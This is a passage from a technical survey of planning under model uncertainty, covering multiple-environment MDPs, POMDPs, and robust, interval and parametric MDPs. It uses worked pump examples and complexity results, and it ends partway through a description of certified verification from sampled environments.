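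To turn it into a task, suppose an agent has $n$ attempts to send a message and chooses channel $a$ or channel $b$ for each. In model 1, attempt $i$ succeeds with probability $1 - 1/v_i$ on channel $a$ and never succeeds on channel $b$. Model 2 swaps the channels. The agent succeeds if at least one attempt gets through, so its failure probability in model 1 is 1 divided by the product of the $v_i$ for the attempts it makes on channel $a$. The same formula gives its failure probability in model 2, using the attempts on channel $b$.

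Let $V$ be the product of all the numbers, and suppose the failure probability must be at most $1/\sqrt{V}$ in both models. Under a deterministic policy, the two failure probabilities multiply to $1/V$, so the policy meets the requirement only if both equal $1/\sqrt{V}$. This happens exactly when the numbers assigned to channel $a$ have the same product as those assigned to channel $b$. For the numbers 2, 3 and 6, the agent can use channel $a$ for the 6 and channel $b$ for the 2 and the 3, and it fails with probability ⅙ in each model.

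If the numbers cannot be divided equally, a randomised policy cannot meet the requirement either. Two positive numbers whose product is $1/V$ add up to at least $2/\sqrt{V}$, with equality only when the two are equal. If no deterministic policy divides the numbers equally, the two failure probabilities of any random mixture therefore add up to more than $2/\sqrt{V}$, so at least one of them exceeds the permitted $1/\sqrt{V}$. For the numbers 2 and 8, the failure probability must be at most ¼, but the lowest the agent can achieve is 5/16, by choosing at random which channel gets the 8.

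The difficulty here comes from the arithmetic of the probabilities, not from the number of models or from long runs.

Raskin and Sankur also consider policies limited to $K$ memory nodes. The equations for checking such a policy contain products of unknowns, because the probabilities of its actions are unknown too. An algorithm can decide in space polynomial in $K$ and the size of the models whether these equations have a solution that meets the exact thresholds.

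### Approximating the value

Most designers would be content to know the worst-case value to within, say, 0.01. The gap problem expresses this as a question with a tolerance. Given a threshold $\alpha$ and a precision $\varepsilon$, the algorithm must answer

- yes, if some policy succeeds with probability at least $\alpha$ in every model;
- no, if every policy has a success probability below $\alpha - \varepsilon$ in some model;
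- either, in the cases between.

An algorithm for the gap problem can approximate the value by repeatedly halving the range in which it may lie. The problem is still NP-hard for two models, but the precision in Raskin and Sankur's hardness proof shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts, so it does not show that the problem is hard at a fixed precision such as 0.01.

In 2025, Chatterjee and colleagues solved the gap problem for any finite number of models and any parity condition. They show that a controller with a bounded number of nodes can imitate any policy to within $\varepsilon$. The controller copies the policy for a fixed number of steps. By then, with high probability, its actions no longer affect the outcome, it has enough evidence to drop some models from the list, or it is in a component where it can collect that evidence. Once it has dropped models, it switches to a controller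 for the shorter list. The algorithm searches for a controller of the required size by solving the equations with the action probabilities as unknowns.

The number of nodes can be doubly exponential, meaning 2 raised to a power that is exponential in the input size, and the algorithm needs doubly exponential memory. For the noisy probe with repeated readings, which has five states, four actions and three models, the bound on the number of nodes at a precision of 0.01 has more than three quintillion digits. The five-reading policy, which comes within 0.01 of the value, needs only a handful of nodes. The result shows that the problem is decidable, whereas the same problem is undecidable for POMDPs, but it does not provide a practical method.

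### The worst case as the least favourable prior

In February 2026, Bordais and Raskin greatly reduced the memory requirement by first solving an easier problem, in which nature draws the model from a known prior $b$. The prior value is the best average success probability that policies can secure,

$$\sup_\sigma \; \sum_{i \in I} b_i \, \mathbb{P}_i^\sigma(\Phi).$$

They prove that the worst-case value equals the lowest prior value over all priors:

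$$\sup_\sigma \; \min_{i \in I} \; \mathbb{P}_i^\sigma(\Phi) \;=\; \inf_b \; \sup_\sigma \; \sum_{i \in I} b_i \, \mathbb{P}_i^\sigma(\Phi).$$

The left side cannot exceed the right, because a policy's average over the models is never below its result in the worst one. The reverse inequality follows from the minimax theorem for zero-sum games, with the agent picking a policy and an opponent picking a prior. If both may randomise, the agent can guarantee as much by choosing first as by responding to the opponent's prior. The proof assumes a finite list of models, so it does not directly cover uncertainty sets such as intervals of probabilities.

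One can check the theorem by hand if the agent takes exactly one reading of the noisy probe and then has to start a pump. Let $r_j$ be the probability that it starts pump $j$ after red, and $g_j$ the probability that it does so after green. Its crash probabilities are

$$c_1 = 0.9\,r_1 + 0.1\,g_1, \qquad c_2 = 0.1\,r_2 + 0.9\,g_2, \qquad c_3 = 0.1\,r_3 + 0.9\,g_3.$$

After a red reading, the agent should avoid pump 1 and choose evenly between the other two. If it always started pump 1 after green, it would crash with probability 0.1 in model 1 and 0.05 in models 2 and 3. It can equalize these probabilities at 1/11 by starting pump 1 with probability 10/11 after green and pumps 2 and 3 with probability 1/22 each. This policy avoids a crash with probability 10/11, or about 0.909, in every model, while the best deterministic policy guarantees 0.9.

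To show that no policy does better, take the prior (9/11, 1/11, 1/11). The average crash probability is then

$$\frac{8.1\,r_1 + 0.1\,r_2 + 0.1\,r_3}{11} + \frac{0.9\,(g_1 + g_2 + g_3)}{11}.$$

The second term is always 0.9/11, since the three probabilities add up to 1, and the first is at least 0.1/11. Every policy's average crash probability is therefore at least 1/11, so its success probability in its worst model is at most 10/11. Under this prior, a green reading leaves all three models equally likely, so the agent has no reason to prefer one pump over another. An even prior is more favourable to the agent and has a value of 14/15.

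### What an average can hide

Finding the least favourable prior gives the right value, but not necessarily a good policy. Several policies reach the best average of 10/11 under that prior, and they differ widely in individual models:

| After red | After green | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| pump 2 | pump 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10/11 |
| pump 2 | pump 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 10/11 |
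| pump 2 or 3, evenly | pump 1 with probability 10/11, otherwise 2 or 3, evenly | 10/11 | 10/11 | 10/11 | 10/11 |

The second policy is optimal for the average, but it crashes nine times out of ten in model 3. A designer who needs a guarantee for every model has to find the right mixture, like the one in the last row.

An average can hide an even worse failure when the prior gives one model a low probability. Suppose the designer gives model 1 a probability of 0.01 and the other two 0.495 each. Even after a red reading, model 1 has a probability of only about 8%, so pump 1 remains the best choice. The policy with the highest average therefore ignores the probe and always starts pump 1. Its average success rate is 99%, but it always crashes in model 1.

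If a policy's average failure probability is $\delta$, its failure probability in model $i$, which has prior probability $b_i$, can be as high as $\delta / b_i$ (or 1, if that is smaller). To guarantee a failure probability of at most 1% in a model with a prior probability of 0.01, the designer would need an average success probability of at least 0.9999.

This discrepancy disappears when the value is 1. Each model's failure probability is at most the average failure probability divided by the smallest prior probability, which is fixed and positive, so policies that bring the average arbitrarily close to zero do the same for every model. A limit-sure guarantee therefore exists under such a prior exactly when one exists for every model, as with almost-sure guarantees. The weights affect only how many observations the agent needs to bring every model's failure probability below a given limit.

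### A smaller search through beliefs

Bordais and Raskin compute a prior value by tracking the agent's belief, the probability of each model given the history, and updating it with Bayes' rule after each observation. When a model's probability becomes very small, the algorithm removes that model and gives its probability to another. This changes the prior value only slightly, because moving a probability of $d$ from one model to another changes it by at most $d$.

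For the noisy probe with an even prior and a precision of 0.01, the algorithm removes any model whose probability falls to about 0.0011. It removes model 1 when green is ahead by three readings, and models 2 and 3 when red is ahead by four. Until then, it computes the value after each possible reading by a recursive call, then solves an ordinary MDP using these values as the chances of winning after each reading.

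The belief may move back and forth, but Bordais and Raskin prove that, whatever policy the agent follows, some model will almost certainly become improbable enough to remove after enough informative observations. This limits the depth of the recursion. The agent can choose actions based on earlier results, so the observations are not independent and Hoeffding's inequality does not apply directly. Bordais and Raskin adapt its proof, using the fact that each informative observation lowers the expected log-odds of a false model by at least a fixed amount.

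Finding the worst-case value then requires a search over priors. Nearby priors have similar values, so a finite grid is enough. At a precision of 0.01, the grid in the proof contains 296,065 priors for three models and about $10^{25}$ for ten. The algorithm can check these priors one at a time, reusing the same memory, but the running time may be enormous. With two models, it can find the lowest value in a few steps by repeatedly narrowing an interval.

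The resulting algorithm solves the gap problem in polynomial space (PSPACE) if the input gives the probabilities in unary, and in exponential space (EXPSPACE) otherwise. Unary writes a number n as n marks, so 1/1000 takes about a thousand marks instead of a few digits. The algorithm therefore needs memory polynomial in the value of the denominators, which can be exponential in their number of digits. It can need this much memory because two models whose probabilities differ by one in a million may take trillions of observations to tell apart, and each observation can add a level to the recursion.

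If every probability takes at most $l$ bits to write, the bound on the number of informative observations grows roughly as $2^{10l}$, which is a polynomial of high degree even when the probabilities are written in unary. A polynomial-time algorithm is unlikely even for two models with probabilities in unary, since it would imply that P equals NP.

### Exact thresholds with unlimited memory

These results leave open whether an algorithm can always decide if some policy, with unlimited memory allowed, succeeds with probability at least $\alpha$ in every model. Raskin and Sankur list algorithms for exact thresholds when memory is fixed and for approximate thresholds when it is unlimited. The two later papers also use approximation.

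However, running the algorithms side by side gives the right answer unless the worst-case value is exactly $\alpha$. If the value is above $\alpha$, some finite-state controller meets the threshold, and a search through controllers of increasing size will find it. If the value is below $\alpha$, a sufficiently precise approximation will show this.

In that case the searches may never end. In the two-pump example, for instance, a policy with infinite memory attains the value of about 0.919, but no finite-state controller does. In other tasks, such as identifying the duplicated card, no policy attains the value. When $\alpha$ is 1, the algorithm for almost-sure guarantees decides whether any policy attains the value, but it does not apply to lower thresholds.

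An engineer can usually avoid the problem by accepting 0.9899 instead of 0.99. Setting a deadline or a requirement on expected reward over a finite horizon also removes the problem, because the agent then has only finitely many possible histories.

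## Finite horizons and agents that do not see the full state

In the tasks so far, the agent sees the current state at every step and is uncertain only about which model is true. Many agents see only part of the state. For example, a robot's camera may show a wall but not which of several identical corridors the robot is in. Such an agent's knowledge of the state can go out of date, because the hidden part may change without any sign, but what it knows about which model is true stays valid because the true model never changes.

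With two pumps and the probe that is right 90% of the time, the agent can rely on repeated readings if the fault never moves. But if the fault jumps to the other pump with probability 1% before each reading, even an agent that was certain where the fault was can give odds of at most 99 to 1 that it is still there after the next possible jump. A reading that agrees raises the odds to at most 891 to 1, so the agent has at least a 1 in 892 chance of starting the faulty pump, however many readings it takes.

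Bayes' rule shows where the difference comes from. Let $b(i)$ be the probability that the agent gives to model $i$. After action $a$ has led from state $s$ to $s'$, the new probability of model $i$ is proportional to

$$b(i)\cdot\delta_i(s,a)(s').$$

In a POMDP, let $b(q)$ be the probability of the hidden state $q$, and let $T(o,q' \mid q,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in $q$ leads to $q'$ and produces observation $o$. The new probability of $q'$ is proportional to

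$$\sum_q b(q)\cdot T(o,q' \mid q,a).$$

A model with probability zero stays at zero because the update only multiplies its probability, but a hidden state with probability zero can become possible again because its update sums over every transition into that state.

### What is harder in a single POMDP

The algorithms for MEMDPs solve the smaller knowledge sets first, which works because a run never returns to a larger set. In a POMDP, the set of states the agent may be in can keep growing and shrinking forever, so the standard algorithm for almost-sure reachability treats all these sets, up to $2^{|S|}-1$, as one graph with cycles. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) proved the matching lower bound, which makes the problem EXPTIME-complete.

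An agent that faces a fixed model can gather evidence first and act on it later, but in a POMDP the evidence may go out of date. Limit-sure reachability is undecidable for POMDPs, even when the agent observes nothing. As Suilen and colleagues note, the environment of such an agent is a probabilistic automaton. No algorithm can decide whether sequences of actions can bring such an automaton to an accepting state with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

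No algorithm can approximate the best probability of reaching a goal in every POMDP either. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) restates the known result that no algorithm can tell POMDPs where this probability is above ⅔ from those where it is below ⅓. However, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of staying safe in every POMDP.

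Deciding whether some policy satisfies a parity objective with probability 1 is also undecidable, but only if policies may use unlimited memory. *What is Decidable about Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with ω-Regular Objectives* (2013) shows that the problem is EXPTIME-complete for finite-memory policies, which is the relevant case for policies that an engineer can build.

### Whether MEMDPs are a kind of POMDP

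Van der Vegt and colleagues call MEMDPs a proper subclass of POMDPs, and Suilen and colleagues call them special POMDPs. Chatterjee and colleagues objected in 2025 that MEMDPs are not a subclass of POMDPs. Each side is right under its own definition of the problem.

Van der Vegt and colleagues turn a list of models into one POMDP by placing copies of the models side by side. Each state of this POMDP is a pair $(s,i)$ of a model state and a model index, so there are only $|S| \cdot |I|$ states. The agent sees $s$ but not $i$, which nature draws uniformly at random before the first step. Choosing a uniform prior does not affect almost-sure guarantees, since they do not depend on the prior's weights.

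Chatterjee and colleagues score a policy by its success probability in the model where it does worst, as if an opponent picked the model after seeing the policy. In a POMDP, the starting distribution is part of the input, so the agent gains nothing by randomising. For the three pumps without a probe, "start pump 1" is optimal in the POMDP with a uniform draw, whereas only a randomised policy is optimal in the MEMDP. The best achievable probability can also differ between the POMDP and the MEMDP, as it did for a single reading of the noisy probe.

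Bordais and Raskin resolve the disagreement in a footnote, where they say that MEMDPs are POMDPs if there is a prior over the models, but not if the model is chosen adversarially. Suilen and Jansen had each co-written one of the papers that called MEMDPs a kind of POMDP. In October 2026, in a paper with Bovy and others, they also wrote that MEMDPs without a distribution over the candidate models are not a subclass of POMDPs.

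An engineer can therefore use an ordinary POMDP solver to check whether some policy reaches a goal with probability 1 in every model. For a threshold such as 0.99, a value below the threshold under the chosen prior shows that no policy meets it in every model. A higher value leaves the question open, because another prior may give a value below the threshold.

### When uncertainty never grows

In an MEMDP with a prior, the agent's uncertainty never grows on average. Some POMDPs share this property even though nobody has written them as lists of models. Bordais and Raskin measure the uncertainty of a belief $b$ by its entropy,

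$$H(b) = -\sum_q b(q)\log_2 b(q),$$

which is 0 when the agent is certain and highest when all states are equally likely. A single observation can still raise it. Suppose an agent is 90% sure of model 1 and the noisy probe then points to model 2. The agent is back at 50%, and its entropy has risen from 0.47 bits to 1. But the probability of such a reading is only 18%. The other reading lowers the entropy to about 0.10 bits, so the average after one reading is 0.26.

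Bordais and Raskin prove that entropy never grows on average if and only if an agent that knows the state for certain still knows it after any action and observation. This condition is necessary because certainty means zero entropy, and an average of non-negative numbers can be zero only if all of them are. It is sufficient because the old state, the action and the observation then determine the new state. An observation cannot, on average, increase the agent's uncertainty about the old state. Once the agent has the observation, the new state depends only on the old one, so it cannot be more uncertain. An algorithm can test the condition in polynomial time by checking every combination of state, action and observation.

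The hidden state may change, as long as it does so predictably. For example, a fault may move from pump to pump on a fixed schedule, but it may not jump at random without a sign.

Bordais and Raskin turn any POMDP that meets the condition into an MEMDP with a prior. They create one candidate model for each possible starting state. Each visible state of the new MEMDP is a list with one entry per possible starting state. The entry gives the state the system would be in now if it had started there, or records that the observations have ruled that start out. The agent can update the list because each new entry follows from the previous entry, the action and the observation. A POMDP with $n$ states can produce up to $(n+1)^n$ lists, or about 26 billion for ten states. The construction preserves the value of any parity condition whose numbers the agent can determine from its observations. The algorithm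 for approximating prior values then applies to the new MEMDP.

Fijalkow and colleagues call these POMDPs posterior-deterministic and approximate their reachability values without building an MEMDP. One of their examples is Tiger, a standard test problem in which an agent listens for a tiger behind one of two doors and then opens a door. Tiger is posterior-deterministic if opening a door ends the game.

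### A fixed number of steps

With a deadline, the problem becomes decidable for POMDPs too. In May 2026, Brice and colleagues studied an agent that faces $n$ candidate POMDPs, so it knows neither the true model nor the full state. The agent acts for $k$ steps and tries to maximise its expected total reward in the worst candidate model. Reaching a goal before a deadline is a special case.

Brice and colleagues prove that deciding whether some policy guarantees a given reward in every candidate POMDP is PSPACE-complete. The problem is already PSPACE-complete for a single POMDP, so having several candidates does not raise its complexity class. The result assumes that the horizon $k$ is written in unary, so the algorithm's memory may grow with $k$ itself.

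The main obstacle in the proof is the size of the policies. With ten possible observations and 20 steps, there are about $10^{20}$ observation sequences, and a deterministic policy may need a separate action for each. The best policy may also have to randomise.

Brice and colleagues first bound how many deterministic policies a randomised policy needs to mix. They represent each deterministic policy as a point whose $n$ coordinates are its expected rewards in the $n$ models. For the three pumps without a probe, the points are (0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0). Randomised policies fill the triangle between them, and its centre is (⅔, ⅔, ⅔). In general, Carathéodory's theorem on convex sets implies that if any policy guarantees a given expected reward in every model, then a mixture of at most $n$ deterministic policies does too.

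The algorithm then searches for these $n$ policies without writing any of them down in full. It guesses an action, goes through the possible observations one at a time, and guesses the rest of the policy after each observation in the same way. After finishing an observation, it keeps only the expected rewards, one per model, and erases the actions. At most $k$ levels are unfinished at any time, so polynomial memory is enough. Once the algorithm has the expected rewards of all $n$ policies, a linear program checks whether some mixture of the policies reaches the required reward in every model. By Savitch's theorem, a deterministic algorithm can solve the same problem in polynomial memory.

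The policies in the best mixture need not be the best in any model. Brice and colleagues give an example with two models, each with its own best action. Tossing a coin to choose between these two actions guarantees an expected reward of ½, while tossing a coin to choose between two other actions, neither of them best in either model, guarantees ¾.

### Which simpler cases stay simple

Some kinds of POMDP are easier to solve than others when there is only one model. In October 2026, Bovy and colleagues worked out which of the easier kinds stay easier with several candidate models and a fixed number of steps. In the table, NP and PSPACE mean that the problem is complete for that class.

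| Kind of model | One model | Several candidate models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sees the state | P | PSPACE |
| The agent sees nothing (blind) | NP | NP |
| Transitions and observations are deterministic | NP | NP |
| Each state reveals itself with its own probability; otherwise the agent sees nothing | NP | PSPACE, even if only these probabilities differ |
| All states reveal themselves with the same probability, strictly between 0 and 1 | NP | NP, if only this probability differs |
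| No restriction | PSPACE | PSPACE |

With one model, the problem is easiest when the agent sees the state. With several models, it is harder for an agent that sees the state than for a blind one, unless NP equals PSPACE. An agent that sees the state collects evidence about which model it is in, so its best action may depend on the whole history. A blind agent collects no evidence, and a deterministic plan for it is a list of actions.

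The proof for blind agents treats a random draw from $n$ blind models as a single blind model with $n$ times as many states. The best response to any prior is therefore a fixed sequence of actions. By the minimax theorem, the best worst-case policy is a mixture of such sequences, and $n$ of them are enough. An algorithm can guess these sequences and find their weights with a linear program. The argument also works for deterministic models, because their best policies have short descriptions. It fails for agents that see the state, because combining fully visible models this way hides which model was drawn.

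Uncertainty about the observations alone can make the problem PSPACE-hard, even if every state has its own signal and the candidate models differ only in which signal belongs to which state. Bovy and colleagues start from the classical hardness proof for POMDPs, which hides a clause of a formula from the agent. They divide the signals into groups, one per clause, and each model matches the groups to the clauses differently. For every clause, there is a model in which that clause produces the signals in group 1. Since the same policy must work in every model, the agent's response to group 1 must make every clause true.

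The problem is easier when the agent observes its current state with the same probability in every state, because seeing the state more often never makes the agent do worse. The candidate model with the lowest observation probability is therefore always the worst case, and an algorithm can ignore the others.

### Policies that cannot remember a coin toss

If a policy may depend only on the current observation and the time, some optimal policy for a single POMDP is deterministic. An algorithm can guess and check such a policy, so the problem is in NP. With several models, the agent may need to randomise, but without memory it cannot recall its earlier random choices.

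Suppose a blind agent moves twice. In model 1 it succeeds only by going left both times, and in model 2 only by going right both times. An agent with memory can toss a coin once to choose a direction and go that way both times, so it succeeds with probability ½ in either model. An agent without memory goes left with probability $p$ on the first move and, independently, with probability $q$ on the second. It succeeds with probability $pq$ in model 1 and $(1-p)(1-q)$ in model 2, and the lower of these is at most ¼.

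Choosing $p$ and $q$ to meet a threshold means solving polynomial inequalities. The class ∃ℝ, short for the existential theory of the reals, contains the problems that reduce in polynomial time to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. A solution may be irrational, as for $x^2 = 2$, so an algorithm cannot always write it out and check it as it would for a problem in NP.

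Finding a policy of this kind for several models is ∃ℝ-complete even if the models are blind and deterministic. Bovy and colleagues prove this by treating each time step as a member of a team that plays against a common opponent. The team members must randomize independently, and finding the best strategy for such a team was already known to be ∃ℝ-hard.

More memory can make the search easier. A blind agent with $n$ candidate models needs to mix at most $n$ action sequences, so $n$ memory nodes are enough to remember which one it drew. The problem is therefore NP-complete if the designer always allows at least $n$ nodes. If the minimum is only $0.9n$, or any other fixed fraction of $n$ below 1, the problem is ∃ℝ-complete. When the agent also receives observations, the problem stays ∃ℝ-complete even with a minimum of $n$ nodes, because the agent may need all its memory to store what it has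 seen. It is an open question whether a larger minimum would put this case in NP.

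## Infinitely many candidate models: intervals, parameters and samples

A finite list of models works when, for example, an obstacle may be in one of a few places. But estimating a probability from data gives a range of possible values. If a robot's wheels slipped on 30 of 100 attempts, the true slip probability could be anything from roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Each value in that range gives a different candidate model, so there are infinitely many models and no algorithm can check them one at a time.

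A *robust MDP* replaces the transition distribution for each state $s$ and action $a$ with a set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of every distribution over the next state that the modeller considers possible. In an *interval MDP*, the modeller specifies these sets with a lower and an upper bound on each transition probability.

Most algorithms for robust MDPs also assume that the uncertainty is *rectangular*, meaning that knowing the true distribution for one state and action would not narrow down the distribution for any other. One can then analyse the problem as if, at every step, an opponent (called the environment in the papers) saw the agent's action and picked the worst distribution in $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$, unconstrained by its earlier choices.

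### Solving for the worst case one step at a time

Let $V(s)$ be the highest probability of reaching a goal that the agent can guarantee from state $s$. It is 1 at the goals, and everywhere else

$$V(s) = \max_{a} \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V(s').$$

This is the usual dynamic-programming equation for an MDP with a minimum added. To solve it, an algorithm sets $V$ to 0 outside the goals and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After $k$ rounds, $V(s)$ is the highest probability of reaching a goal within $k$ steps that the agent can guarantee. As $k$ grows, the values converge to the corresponding probabilities with no step limit.

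The minimum is over infinitely many distributions, but intervals make it easy to find. It is reached by shifting as much probability as the intervals allow from the next states with the highest values to those with the lowest. Suppose an action leads to three states with estimated probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, each uncertain by 0.1, and the values of these states are 1, 0.5 and 0. The estimates give the action a value of 0.65. Moving 0.1 from the first state to the third lowers the value to 0.55, which is the minimum. With $n$ next states, most of the computation is sorting them by value, which takes time proportional to $n \log n$.

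The equation depends on rectangularity. The environment's choice now does not restrict its later choices, so $V(s')$ is the same however the run reached $s'$. The agent therefore needs no memory, except for the number of steps left if there is a deadline.

A deadline of $k$ steps takes $k$ rounds, which is polynomial if the input gives $k$ in unary. The problem also takes polynomial time if each step's cost counts for a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of the previous step's. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, prove this for sets in which every transition probability at a given state and action has the same margin of error. Their algorithm computes the environment's best response to the current policy, improves the policy against that response, and repeats. With $n$ states and $m$ actions, the number of improvements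 is at most proportional to

$$n \cdot m \cdot \frac{\log(1-\gamma)}{\log \gamma}.$$

For 100 states and 4 actions, this expression is about 183,000 when $\gamma = 0.99$ and 2.8 million when $\gamma = 0.999$. It grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so the result does not cover temporal specifications, which do not discount later events.

### The environment as a second player

For temporal specifications without a deadline, researchers use the theory of stochastic games. A turn-based stochastic game is an MDP in which an opponent chooses the action in some states. Splitting each step in two turns a robust MDP into such a game. The agent first chooses action $a$ in state $s$. The opponent then moves in a new state $(s,a)$, where its actions are the corners of $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$. By randomising among the corners, it can produce any distribution in the set.

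In August 2026, Latha, Reji and colleagues proved in *Solving Robust POMDPs with ω-regular Objectives via Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that this translation preserves the value of every parity condition. They also gave a translation in the other direction, from games to robust MDPs. In October, Latha, Žikelić and colleagues proved in *Reward Objectives for Robust (PO)MDPs* a similar equivalence for total, discounted and long-run average rewards.

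Because the translations work in both directions, robust MDPs are as hard as games. Deciding whether a player can reach a goal with probability above ½ in a simple stochastic game is in both NP and coNP, so a "yes" and a "no" both have proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. But as of October 2026, no polynomial-time algorithm for finding the answer was known. The problem remains hard with intervals, because an interval from 0 to 1 for every next state lets the environment choose freely, as an opponent in a game does.

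The translation can also make the problem much larger. If an action has 20 possible next states, each with a probability between 0.04 and 0.06, the set has 184,756 corners, one for each way to set ten of the probabilities to 0.06 and the other ten to 0.04.

For guarantees with probability 1, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Qualitative Analysis of ω-Regular Objectives on Robust MDPs*, avoid listing the corners. Their algorithm for reachability repeats three operations:

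1. Find the states from which the agent can reach a goal with positive probability, whatever the environment does. Let $B$ be the set of all other states.
2. Find every state from which the environment can bring the run into $B$ with positive probability, whatever the agent does.
3. Delete these states, along with every action that could lead to them.

It stops when $B$ is empty. The agent then has a memoryless policy that never leaves the remaining states and reaches a goal from each of them with at least some fixed positive probability. The agent can keep trying indefinitely, so it reaches a goal with probability 1.

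The algorithm only has to test whether the environment can reach or avoid a given set of states in one step. With intervals, the environment can avoid a set if every state in it has a lower bound of 0 and the upper bounds of the other states add up to at least 1. The number of tests is at most proportional to $|S|^3$ for reachability. For a parity condition whose largest number is $d$, it is at most proportional to $|S|^{d+2}$, and a second version of the algorithm lowers the exponent to the order of $\log d$. In experiments with a one-minute limit per task, the reachability algorithm solved 426 of 432 tasks. An earlier game-based method solved 81 of the 288 tasks it applied to.

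Asadi and colleagues also prove that whatever the agent can achieve limit-surely in a rectangular robust MDP, it can achieve almost surely. This fails for a finite list of models, as in the duplicate-card game, where the player gathers evidence about a fact that never changes. In a rectangular robust MDP, the environment can choose new probabilities at every step, so the agent can't learn anything about the future from past frequencies.

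This also explains why an infinite set of models can be easier to handle than a short list:

| Question | Rectangular intervals | Finite list of models |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal within $k$ steps with a given probability | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Reach a goal with probability 1 | polynomial time | PSPACE-complete |
| Reach a goal with a given probability, no deadline | in NP and coNP | NP-hard even for two models |

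### False alarms on the pumps

Putting the models into a rectangular set might avoid the computation that a list requires, but for the three pumps with the clean probe, the smallest such set allows every outcome that occurs in at least one model. The probe may therefore read red or green, and any pump may crash or work.

The policy "on red start pump 2, on green start pump 1" is safe in all three models. But the environment in the robust MDP can give a green reading, as in model 2, and then make pump 1 crash, as in model 1, although no model on the list allows both. Since the environment can make any pump crash after any reading, the method reports that no safe policy exists and that the agent cannot guarantee any positive probability of success. Merging the models without first redirecting the revealing transitions causes the same error.

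The method is too pessimistic even without the probe. Choosing a pump at random succeeds with probability ⅔ in each of the three models, but the environment in the robust MDP can respond after the agent draws a pump and make that pump crash. Under a weaker assumption, *s-rectangularity*, the environment must choose the distributions for all actions in a state together, before the agent's action is drawn, which restores the value of ⅔. Adding the probe does not raise this value, because the environment can still behave as in model 1 after a green reading.

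A policy that passes the robust check also passes in every listed model, because the environment's options include always following any one of those models. A failed check may be a false alarm, so the engineer can still check a promising policy in each listed model separately. If that policy fails in any of them, another policy may still pass in all of them, and only a search that considers the listed models together can rule this out.

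In this example, the modeller can remove the false alarm by leaving model 1's outcomes out of the set for the state after a green reading, since a green reading never occurs in model 1. Pump 1 is then certain to work in that state, and the robust method finds the safe policy. In general, however, this approach requires storing the knowledge set in the state, which makes the computation exponential again. It does not help with the noisy probe, because both readings are possible in every model.

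Sometimes the environment really has the freedom that a rectangular set allows. If the fault can move to another pump after the reading, then a green reading followed by a crash of pump 1 is a real danger. The three fixed models would then understate the risk, and the robust method would correctly reject the policy.

### When the same unknown appears in several places

Suppose a sorting machine sends each part through two identical gates. A gate turns a part left with an unknown probability $q$ and right otherwise, and a part ends in the correct bin only if both gates turn it the same way. The success probability is

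$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

The success probability is 1 if $q$ is 0 or 1, and it falls to its minimum of ½ when $q = ½$. An engineer who tests only the two extreme values will therefore miss the worst case. A rectangular set underestimates the worst-case success probability as 0, because it lets the second gate always turn the part the opposite way from the first.

A *parametric MDP* avoids both errors by writing the transition probabilities as functions of shared parameters such as $q$. But finding the worst parameter values can be hard even when the agent has no choices. A process built from a logical formula with $m$ clauses of three literals each shows why. Each variable in the formula becomes a parameter $x_i$ between 0 and 1. The process picks a clause uniformly at random and goes through its literals. It crashes with probability $x_i$ at the literal $x_i$ and with probability $1-x_i$ at $\lnot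 x_i$, and otherwise moves on to the next literal. If it gets through all three, it ends safely.

The process can crash with probability 1 only if every clause contains a literal whose crash probability is exactly 1. Parameter values that achieve this exist exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether they exist is NP-hard. If the formula is not satisfiable, the crash probability is at most $1 - 1/m$. The problem is hard because the same $x_i$ can appear in several clauses. With rectangular uncertainty, each occurrence could take its own value, and the environment could always force a crash.

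Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2013) that robust MDPs with general, non-rectangular sets are NP-hard. For parametric MDPs, Suilen and colleagues cite a stronger result about checking whether a given memoryless, deterministic policy works for all parameter values. This check is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution (the problem that defines the class ∃ℝ), and at least as hard as deciding whether it has none. Polynomials arise because a fixed policy's success probability is a ratio of two polynomials in the parameters. With a finite list of models, the same check requires solving only one set of linear equations per model.

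Suilen and colleagues point out that much of the research on parametric MDPs looks for one choice of parameters for which every policy works, as a designer might when setting the parameters of a protocol. Looking for one policy that works for all parameters reverses the order of the quantifiers.

An engineer could replace the continuous range with a grid and use the methods for finite lists. But a drone benchmark from this field has 15 parameters, and a grid with 11 values for each would contain about 4 quadrillion models. The grid could also miss unsafe parameter values between its points.

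### Guarantees from sampled models

Another approach is to draw models at random and accept that the policy may do badly in a small share of all models. In *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes*, Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2023) sample a finite number of parameter settings and compute a policy that is robust to all of them, aiming for it to perform well in unseen environments too. They assume that the transition probabilities of each sampled model are known exactly.

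Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2025), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, drop that assumption. In their main example, a drone has to reach a target without hitting obstacles, and the wind affects how it moves. Each new day of flying samples a new environment, but the engineer sees only the flights, not the underlying probabilities. The certificate must therefore allow for the possibility that the sampled days are unrepresentative, and that the flights on any one day may misrepresent that day's conditions.

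In most of their experiments, Schnitzer and colleagues draw 600 environments and use half to train a policy and half to verify it. One of their training methods merges the estimated intervals. If the slip probability lies between 0.1 and 0.15 in one environment and between 0.3 and 0.4 in another, the merged interval runs from 0.1 to 0.4. The result is a rectangular interval MDP, which allows combinations of conditions that never occur together, so the policy may be too cautious. The other method uses reinforcement learning to improve performance in the worst training environment. The certificate is valid whichever method produces the policy, because it relies only on the verification environments.

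Verification has three steps:

1. In each verification environment, use up to a million runs to estimate an interval for every unknown transition probability. The chance that any interval in that environment misses the true value must be at most $\gamma$, which is 0.0001 in the experiments.
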